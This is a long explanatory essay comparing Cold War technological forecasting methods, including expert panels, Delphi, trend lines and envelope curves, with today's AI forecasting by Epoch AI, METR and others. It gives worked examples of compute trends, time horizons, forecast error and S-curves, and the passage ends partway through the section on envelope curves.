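# Cold War technology forecasting and AI forecasting today: shared methods and lessons

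## Technological forecasting after 1945 and AI forecasting today

Technological forecasting uses explicit methods to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform or how widely it will spread. It became an organised discipline in the United States after 1945, when the armed forces wanted to know which research would matter in the next war. By the end of the 1960s it had handbooks, symposia and corporate customers. Forecasters extended trend lines, questioned panels of experts and drew up schedules of technical targets.

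Over roughly the last decade, a handful of organisations, mostly nonprofits, have taken up similar work on artificial intelligence. They chart how much computation goes into AI models, measure the length of the tasks the models can finish, and ask experts when particular milestones will come. It is an open question how much of this they inherited and how much they worked out for themselves. Answering it requires identifying which of the old methods recur and how each one reached today's groups. A method can pass through books and teachers, come from a neighbouring field such as survey research, or occur to two people independently. The older field's mistakes are also on record, so the comparison has a practical use in checking which safeguards against them today's groups have in place.

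### From *Toward New Horizons* to the handbooks

In September 1944 Henry Arnold, commanding general of the US Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán for a report on the future of air power. The scientists who had improved the Air Forces' radar, engines and explosives would soon return to their universities, and Arnold wanted to keep some ties with them. According to *Prophecy Fulfilled*, by the Air Force historian Gorn (1994), he also wanted to know how much of the air power budget should go to research and development, and how far the government should pay for peacetime science in universities and industry.

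Few forecasts have led to decisions as directly as *Toward New Horizons* (1945). Von Kármán produced the fourteen-volume report with 33 academics he recruited, mainly from the California Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He recommended that the Air Forces support research continuously and apply the results quickly, and that they create a separate agency for aeronautical research. According to *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), the Air Force did both, setting up a Scientific Advisory Board in 1947 and a research command in 1950.

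The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that modern technology forecasting "arguably" began with this report. Eminent people studied the evidence, talked to one another and wrote down what they thought. The Council's committee notes common problems with this method, including that a forceful member can sway the others and that a group that talks openly can drift into agreement. RAND, a research corporation whose early work in the late 1940s included helping the Air Force with forecasting, developed the anonymous expert survey called Delphi partly to avoid these problems.

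The Air Force kept commissioning big forecasts about once a decade. Summer studies at Woods Hole in 1957 and 1958 dealt largely with the military uses of space, and Project Forecast (1964) tried to connect national policy with new weapons. Two more forecasts followed, in 1975 and 1986. Gorn finds that outside scientists played a smaller part in each study and the service's own engineers a larger one. Von Kármán had wanted outsiders because he thought they would be fresh and disinterested. The institution he created survived but moved to short-term advice on narrower subjects.

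Military money also funded much of the rest of the field. Andersson's *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012) traces the forecasting boom of the early 1960s to a network of American security and political institutions in which RAND and the Ford Foundation were prominent. Military planners wanted to anticipate Soviet nuclear strategy. Civilian officials hoped the same techniques would let them see further ahead in economic and social policy, and their departments adopted forecasting much as they adopted the Pentagon's budgeting methods.

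*Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (Martino and Oberbeck, 1967), the proceedings of an October 1967 symposium at Alamogordo, New Mexico, shows how the field worked in practice. One participant remarked that Project Forecast had never been cheap and that the Navy was about to spend millions of dollars on a forecast of its own. Marvin Cetron and Donald Smith, who both worked for the Navy, used the marine gas turbine to explain what the Navy wanted from this spending. They had plotted the turbine's history component by component. Compressors and combustion chambers were already close to their practical limit of efficiency, while the temperature at which turbines could run was still rising. Research money should therefore go to blade cooling and heat-resistant materials, with little going to compressors.

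Their procedure then turned such judgments into a ranking. Evaluators scored each proposed project for its value to 29 categories of naval warfare and its chance of technical success, and a computer calculated the programme's value at three funding levels. The form also had a section, headed "sacred cow?", on how the project would be received in Washington. This is unusually candid for a planning document and suggests that the forecast was one input among several.

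Companies had also begun to pay for forecasts, but in 1967 it was still hard to show that forecasts affected decisions. At TRW, a manufacturer of car parts, electronics and spacecraft, Harper North had asked 27 engineers and scientists to predict technical events of the next twenty years that would affect the firm's products, and they produced 401 predictions. Colleagues asked for more than 400 copies of the resulting booklet, but North admitted at Alamogordo that nobody had yet made formal use of it in planning. He was running a second exercise partly to change that. Norman Dalkey of RAND knew of no case in which Delphi had explicitly supported a specific policy decision.

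The handbooks of technological forecasting date from this period. *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, an article in the October 1966 issue of *Management Science*, noted that government and industrial leaders were using the term more and more but agreed little on what it meant. In July 1967 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a survey of the field with the same main title. In it, Jantsch (1967) set out a framework for the techniques and their organisation, described who was using them and added an annotated bibliography. Robert Ayres followed with *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969), and Joseph Martino, the Air Force major who had co-edited the Alamogordo proceedings, published *Technological Forecasting for Decisionmaking* in 1972. The last two titles suggest that the field saw itself as a service to planners.

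The National Research Council still takes that view of the job. It judges a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, whether or not the forecast was accurate. This is reasonable, since a warning that people heed may never come true, but it makes it hard to show that a forecast failed. Nobody can observe what people would have decided without the forecast, and a forecaster whose dates were wrong can always say that the exercise improved the client's thinking.

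In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, Hetman counted dozens of forecasting techniques, or hundreds with all their variants. He attributed part of the growth in their number to teams that adjusted an existing technique to fit their problem and then gave it a new name. This happened within a single field, among people who went to the same conferences. A new name on a method today is therefore weak evidence that the method is new.

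### What is likely and what is wanted

Hetman opens with a distinction found throughout the literature, between exploratory and normative forecasting. Exploratory forecasters try to foresee what will happen by reasoning forward from past data. Normative forecasters choose a desirable state of affairs at a future date and try to steer events towards it. They reason back from that date to the present, asking at each step what would have to be in place beforehand. Hetman lists Jantsch's 1967 survey as a source for the distinction.

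Forward projection assumes that the conditions behind a past trend will hold until the forecast date, which Hetman thought hard to justify for anything social. Working backwards from a goal relies less on past trends, but it brings in the planner's values, which are also a product of the present, and it doesn't show that the goal is reachable. A statement such as "turbines will run at 2,300°F by 1980" could be either kind of forecast, and a reader who can't tell which it is can't know what evidence would count against it.

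In practice, planners combined reasoning back from a goal with projecting past trends forward. *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* describes Cetron and Smith's scheme for the Navy, which began with wartime missions such as finding and destroying targets. From each mission it worked down to the ships required, then to their propulsion, and finally to parts such as the boiler or the turbine. At each level, the planners drew a curve of past performance and extended it to see whether performance was likely to be good enough in time. Where the curve fell short of the need, they had a reason to fund improvements.

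The distinction also had a political side. Andersson describes a long dispute between people who thought the future could be studied scientifically, through traces a trained observer could already detect, and people who thought it was for societies to imagine and choose. Many in the second group objected particularly to the nuclear strategists, above all Herman Kahn, and by the late 1960s they were calling their own work futures studies. The sociologist Daniel Bell stood somewhere between the two groups. He wanted forecasts to lay out alternatives for governments and had little interest in prediction for its own sake.

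Forecasts from any period can also be sorted by the kind of event they predict. Hetman reprints James Bright's list of seven such events. The first six are in sequence: scientists acquire some piece of knowledge, a laboratory demonstrates a capability, someone builds a full-scale prototype, a first customer uses it, many customers adopt it, and social consequences follow. The seventh reverses the order, with future conditions requiring somebody to create a new capability. Years can separate one event from the next. Bright complained that people carelessly mixed these events up, and the phrase "when AI arrives" can cause the same confusion.

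### Today's AI forecasters

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models. According to its *Making sense of AI*, the group became an organisation after the success of a 2022 paper on trends in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It now keeps databases on models, chips, data centres and investment, tests new models, and forecasts how far the growth can continue and how it will affect the economy. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, names policy experts, journalists and AI developers as the intended readers. The British government's technology department has used Epoch AI's work to inform policy.

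METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what AI models can do and what dangers they may pose. It is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Bright's terms, this measures demonstrated capability, which is some way short of adoption. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, and they were becoming too easy for the models, so the measure needs updating. METR also advises AI companies on their safety policies and has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at one of them, Anthropic, in October 2026.

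The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, studies how soon AI could take over AI research and what would follow. It is known mainly for *AI 2027*, a narrative published in April 2025 that gives dates for events and covers their social and geopolitical consequences. The project also maintains a quantitative model of AI timelines. Other forecasters build on this model, and a researcher at METR published a simplified version in February 2026.

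The Forecasting Research Institute works with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who became known for comparing experts' predictions with what actually happened. The institute asks specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on shorter-range questions) about AI progress and catastrophic risk, and collects their answers as probabilities. Its work is intended mainly for policymakers and philanthropic funders.

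AI Impacts, founded in the mid-2010s, is best known for large surveys of researchers who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimate, among other things, when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Journalists and policy writers often quote the median answers.

Most of these groups publish their forecasts openly, whereas the Air Force, the Navy and TRW commissioned forecasts for their own planning. Their funding makes the contrast less sharp. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $48 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, far more than from any other donor. It also lists paid or joint work with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the European Union's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch AI takes no position on policy and asks for editorial control over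 what it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it has a modest financial stake in the industry whose growth it forecasts.

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known test of mathematical ability, and Sevilla concedes in *What is Epoch?* that Epoch AI told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Epoch AI has since promised to tell them unprompted. Von Kármán's successors in the Air Force had a different problem, because their reports came increasingly from inside the organisation that would act on them. In both cases, readers need to know how free the forecaster was to give an unwelcome answer.

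### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Much of the evidence in this field, old and new, consists of quantities that multiply by a roughly constant factor each year. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and quadruples annually grows to 4, 16, 64 and then 256 over four years. Although the growth rate is constant, an ordinary graph shows the early points almost flat along the bottom and the last one far above them, which makes it look as though something dramatic happened in the fourth year.

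A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. Equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, and the quadrupling quantity becomes a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth. The doubling time expresses the same rate as a duration. If a quantity multiplies by $g$ each year, its doubling time in months is

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\log 2}{\log g}$$

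and for $g = 4$ this gives six months, as it should, since two doublings make a quadrupling.

The training compute of notable AI models was growing about fourfold a year when Filan interviewed Sevilla in 2024 for *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. The computing power that a given sum of money could buy was rising by only about 35% a year. Filan wondered whether that made the first trend twelve times as fast as the second. Sevilla suggested comparing them in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Quadrupling is about 0.6 of an order of magnitude a year and 35% growth is about 0.13, so by this measure training compute was growing nearly five times as fast. It was doubling every six months, while the computing power a given sum could buy was doubling about every 28 months. Sevilla said most of the gap came from developers' willingness to spend more money.

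The scale also changes what counts as a large error. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch AI's estimate of the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra model could be off by a factor of five. On a trend that quadruples every year, that amounts to about fourteen months of growth, which is tolerable in a forecast spanning decades. An error in the slope is more serious because it compounds over the length of the forecast.

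## Extending a trend line

Trend extrapolation is a more careful version of extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale with a ruler. The forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to estimate future values. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) review 25 studies that used the method and point out that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve. The forecaster has to make other choices before choosing a curve, and some of them matter more.

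### From record values to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a figure of merit, a single measured quantity that represents the technology's progress. For aircraft it might be top speed, and for lamps the light produced per watt. The forecaster then collects record values and their dates, leaving out ordinary products because a slow, cheap aircraft built in 1960 doesn't show what engineers could do that year.

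Next the forecaster takes the logarithm of each record and fits a straight line,

$$\log y = a + bt$$

in which $y$ is the figure of merit, $t$ is the date and $b$ is the slope, which fixes the doubling time. Putting a later date in for $t$ gives the forecast. It remains to state how far off the forecast could be, which takes more thought than the rest of the procedure and which forecasters have often skipped.

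Ralph Lenz, who worked in development planning for the Air Force, made an early attempt to give forecasters explicit rules in his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (Lenz, 1959). The most famous trend line of the 1960s came from industry. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in the magazine *Electronics* in April 1965.

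An integrated circuit holds many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Adding components lowers the cost of each one until defects start to ruin too many chips, so at any given time there is a chip size at which each component costs least. Moore measured progress by the number of components on a chip of that size. This was a good measure because a manufacturer couldn't raise it by building one huge, unsaleable chip.

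Moore had five data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to about 60 components on a chip in 1965. The number had roughly doubled each year, and ten more doublings would take it to 65,000 by 1975. He gave no range of error, writing only that the rate was less certain over the longer term, though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, which reduces growth over a decade from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of 32.

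### Training compute and time horizons

Epoch AI has far more data than Moore had. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated in November, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at any time) has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. That is fivefold a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Extending the line by four years multiplies training compute by another 625, and Epoch AI thinks the trend will probably continue through 2030.

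Sevilla's 2024 figure was fourfold a year, which would give a 256-fold increase over the same four years. At least part of the gap may come from a change in which models Epoch AI counts, since the fourfold rate was for notable AI models in general and the fivefold rate is for leading language models. A reader comparing the two rates could easily mistake this change for an acceleration.

METR's figure of merit takes more work to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing trading strategies run up to thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. For most tasks,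 the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale that one very slow person doesn't distort much.

Each AI model then tried every task about eight times. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this decline for each model with a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. The same curve gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is four to six times shorter than $h$.

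Kwa and colleagues then fitted a trend line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The models ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The name "time horizon" is misleading. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It also doesn't have an even chance on every such task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

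These details matter because many people rely on the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### The line from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 METR put the horizon of the best public models at about an hour. Twenty months later, at one doubling every seven months, it should have been

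$$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

Doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the ends of the interval, give horizons of about 13 and 6 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. After less than two years, the 2025 line was too low by a factor of nearly four.

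The comparison is rough because METR used different tasks at the start and end of the twenty months. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The new set includes much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some that are more open-ended. The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. Running the new rate backwards gives some idea of the mismatch. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would grow 47-fold in twenty months, which would put the March 2025 horizon at about 35 minutes instead of an hour.

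Even so, much of the miss probably comes from the slope. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. In January, METR (2026) revised its task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* and found that horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on the revised ones. A forecaster could choose between a slow rate drawn from six years of data and a fast rate drawn from two. In hindsight, neither rate held for the whole period. Starting from one hour in March 2025, doubling every 109 days gives about 48 hours by November 2026, and doubling every 89 days gives more than 100.

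Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a forecast that weighed the long-run trend against a recent speed-up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed somewhat for the speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. By March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, and her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

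METR's figure in November was much closer to the January guess. This only partly supports the trend line, since the new tasks are harder and a model that reaches 27 hours on them might have reached more on the old ones. Cotra also had other evidence, including AI agents that had written a browser and a C compiler. But she changed her forecast a lot in two months on a very noisy estimate, and the published measurements have so far changed much less.

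### How the error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large an error forecasters should expect when predicting a technology's cost, using technologies whose later costs they already knew.

Ordinary line-fitting treats each departure from the line as a passing disturbance, after which the technology returns to its trend. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

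$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$ whose standard deviation is $K$. Each year starts where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate, and a year of poor progress leaves the technology permanently behind its old line.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they take the latest value and add $\tau$ times the average yearly change over the past $m$ years. The forecast can go wrong because of shocks still to come, and also because the forecaster has misjudged the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. If errors are measured in units of $K$, the expected squared error is

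$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even with endless data. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from the misjudged drift. It becomes the larger of the two once $\tau$ exceeds $m$, which is when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate $K$ from the same short record. Taking square roots gives the typical error, in multiples of $K$:

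| Yearly changes on record ($m$) | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year to later years that have already happened. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, among them transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. From each possible starting year, they forecast up to twenty years ahead using only the latest six years of data available at that point, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

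The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for such runs fitted well. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Too few series were longer than that for a good test.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They judged which technologies were improving by looking at the whole record, which nobody could have done at the time. This excluded nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. AI forecasters have a similar problem, since they chose their trends partly because they had been steep.

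Time horizons aren't costs, so applying the formula to them gives only a sense of scale. In March 2025 METR had about six years of data, so $m = 6$ and the typical error of a twenty-month forecast is about $1.9K$. Hard disks had a $K$ of 0.32, and DNA sequencing, which improved fastest of the 53 technologies, had a $K$ of 0.83. If horizons progress as steadily as hard disks did, a forecast of 7 hours will typically be off by a factor of 1.8, for a range of 4 to 13 hours. If they are as erratic as DNA sequencing, the factor is 4.8 and the range is 1.5 to 35 hours. An outcome of 27 hours would be well outside the first range but within the second. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be more erratic, which is a reason to prefer the wider range.

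METR's interval of 166 to 240 days translates into a range of only 6 to 13 hours because it covers the chance that other tasks would have given a different slope, but not the chance that progress will change pace. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing their tasks and attempts at random and refitting the line. They discuss changes of pace separately. They extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If models start from 27 hours in November 2026 and their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

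METR does better here than Moore, who stated no error. But putting odds on an extrapolated trend is an old idea. Farmer and Lafond mention a forecaster named McCrory, cited in Jantsch's 1967 survey, who assumed a bell-shaped distribution to calculate the probability that a technology would meet a target by a given date.

### What the vertical axis measures

A trend line is useful only if its units mean the same thing at both ends. A kilowatt-hour hasn't changed since 1960, so forecasters can compare the cost of generating one across decades. But television sets have improved so much that the falling price per set understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond call such changes in quality a ubiquitous problem and say they would have had little data left if they had dropped every questionable case.

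Training compute is a figure of merit with a fairly stable unit, the arithmetic operation. But it measures what goes into a model, and developers can use far more of it without getting a proportionate gain in what the model can do.

The time horizon measures output, but what an extra hour represents may change as the horizon grows. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can split a month-long project, and a year-long project is often a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, going from 80 to 160 hours may require a much smaller improvement in capability than going from one hour to two.

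Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection to every measure of AI progress. A claim that AI is improving exponentially, or slowing down, requires a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, as each degree Celsius is an equal amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Two current charts support this argument, because progress looks linear on one and exponential on the other. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while METR's horizons have grown exponentially over much the same period.

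The objection weakens sweeping claims about capability in general much more than it weakens a narrow forecast. Someone who wants to know when models will finish 40-hour software tasks with checkable answers can extrapolate the horizon without believing that it measures intelligence.

METR has examined how well the narrow measure applies to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance on them improved at a similar pace. In a small trial with METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. On that evidence, an eight-hour horizon may correspond to less than two hours' work by someone who knows the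 project.

Other evidence suggests a larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, though the conversion would have to be very inaccurate to produce a factor of 33. He also found that the gap was widening, which would make the trend line's slope misleading as well as its level. METR's November update included some work that calls for judgment. Models designed new tests for AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

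### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The rate at which the cost of AI falls depends even more clearly on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months for a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

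Earlier estimates vary just as much, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several of them. Some track the price per token, the small unit of text that developers use to charge for their models. Others track the cost of getting a correct answer on a particular test, such as the mathematics tests MATH 500 or AIME 2024.

| Measure | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training frontier models | rises 3.5-fold | Epoch AI |
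| AI chip performance per dollar | rises 1.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Price per token at a fixed level of performance | falls 10- to 1,000-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
| Cost of a correct answer on MATH 500 | falls 24.5-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
| Cost of a correct answer on AIME 2024 | falls 3.2-fold | *The Price of Progress* |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A hospital that wants to keep using a model as good as today's should look at the falling prices, while a company planning to train the next frontier model faces rising costs. A rate taken from one measure can mislead when applied to another. Suppose a firm budgets for a 13-fold fall in costs each year, but the costs of its task fall at the AIME 2024 rate. After two years, the firm will expect costs to have fallen 169-fold, when they have fallen only about tenfold.

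### Few long tasks

Moore's trend line had five data points. METR has many more models to plot, but its data still cover only a few years and are scarcest for the long tasks that determine its latest results. METR measured how long people took on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 suite, and staff or outside experts estimated the times for the rest. METR found that the change of tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

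In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported how much its results change under other reasonable assumptions, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. In another check, METR's researcher changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. The horizon fell because failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which put the halfway point further out. The note also describes a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

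The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler redid METR's calculations, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues had explained that all the models face the same tasks, so if the tasks are easier than their labels suggest, all the horizons shift together and the slope stays the same.

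The argument fails if the errors differ between short and long tasks. For example, more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this. Replacing some of the tasks can also change the slope by more than 10%, as it did in January, when the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

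METR hasn't solved the problem of the short series, but it publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so an outsider could check how much the problem matters. The forecasters at TRW and in the Navy had less reason to invite outside checks.

### The causes behind the line

Hetman worried about whether the conditions behind a trend would last, and a forecaster has to know what those conditions are to judge this. Cetron and Smith looked for them in the components of the gas turbine. Epoch AI does something similar for training compute, attributing its growth to developers using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. It estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together, these increases would raise training compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth.

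Most of the growth in training compute, then, comes from higher spending. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will be succeeded in four years by one that costs $150 billion. Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training compute and chip sales both kept growing at their current rates for four years, the largest training runs would need about sixteen times their present share of new chips, unless they also ran for much longer. Anyone who extends the compute trend to 2030 is assuming that developers can get both the money and the chips.

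METR has no comparable breakdown for time horizons. It uses an exponential curve because that fit much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves it tried in 2025. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are sensible reasons for preferring one curve to another, but they don't help a forecaster anticipate a change in pace. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons to better reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to recover from mistakes, but forecasters have no growth rate to extend for any of these.

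A causal variable doesn't necessarily improve the forecast, however. The main alternative to forecasting costs by date is Wright's law, which ties costs to the total number of units produced so far, on the idea that producers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods by hindcasting and finds that their errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. Production often grows at a steady rate, and when it does, the two methods give similar forecasts. Training compute has likewise grown steadily since 2020, so a forecast of time horizons based on compute would differ much from one based on dates only if that growth sped up or slowed down.

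## Envelope curves and the end of a growth phase

By 1967 the Navy's planners had noticed that the compressors in marine gas turbines were close to their practical limit. Most technologies eventually reach this point. A forecaster can then predict that progress will stop, or that engineers will find another way to do the same job. Cold War forecasters used the envelope curve to make the second kind of prediction.

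### The S-curve and its ceiling

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its usual formula is the logistic:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(t-m)/w}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling and $m$ is the midpoint, the date when performance reaches half the ceiling and is rising by the largest amount per year. The remaining quantity, $w$, sets the pace: going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about $4.4w$. The proportional growth rate at any moment is

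$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

While $y$ is tiny compared with $L$, this rate is almost constant, so the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If a forecaster fits an exponential to the earliest years and extends it, the line is only 11% too high when the technology reaches 10% of its ceiling. It is double the true value at the midpoint and ten times the true value at 90% of the ceiling. A gap of 11% is too small to see in most records. The cost of hard disks, for example, typically strayed from its trend by more than 30% in a single year. *Technological forecasting*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also warns that an exponential is indistinguishable from the early stages of a logistic curve.

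The forecaster therefore has to find the ceiling outside the early data. Hetman reprints a chart of the speed of American combat aircraft, with an exponential trend and an S-curve drawn through the same history. The S-curve's ceiling is orbital velocity, 17,400 mph, which the chart labels a natural limit. The formula printed beside it gives about 1,500 mph for 1960, close to what the fastest fighters then reached, and nearly 10,000 mph for 2000. No American combat aircraft in 2000 could reach a quarter of that speed. Orbital velocity was a real limit, but heat, cost and a lack of military need stopped the rise long before aircraft got near it.

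Forecasters can also set the ceiling too low or the pace too slow. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on the energy transition, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves. He notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

### Drawing the envelope

To draw an envelope curve, a forecaster plots the S-curves of successive technologies that serve the same function and then draws the curve that touches them all. Hetman says the main advantage of this method is that it avoids the saturation that occurs in a forecast limited to one technology. Extending the envelope gives a forecast even for technologies nobody has invented yet.

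Suppose each generation's ceiling is ten times the last one's and a new generation arrives every five years. The envelope then grows about 58% a year, since $10^{1/5} \approx 1.58$, and doubles every 18 months. If $w$ is one year, each generation's performance multiplies by 2.7 a year at first but eventually hardly improves at all. The envelope touches each S-curve when that generation's own growth has slowed to 58% a year. Here that happens at 54% of its ceiling, so the technology is already past its midpoint when it is doing best against the long-run trend.

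Now suppose one successor comes five years late and the rest follow at the usual intervals. The table gives the performance the current generation has reached by the end of each period.

| Year | Every successor on time | One successor five years late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

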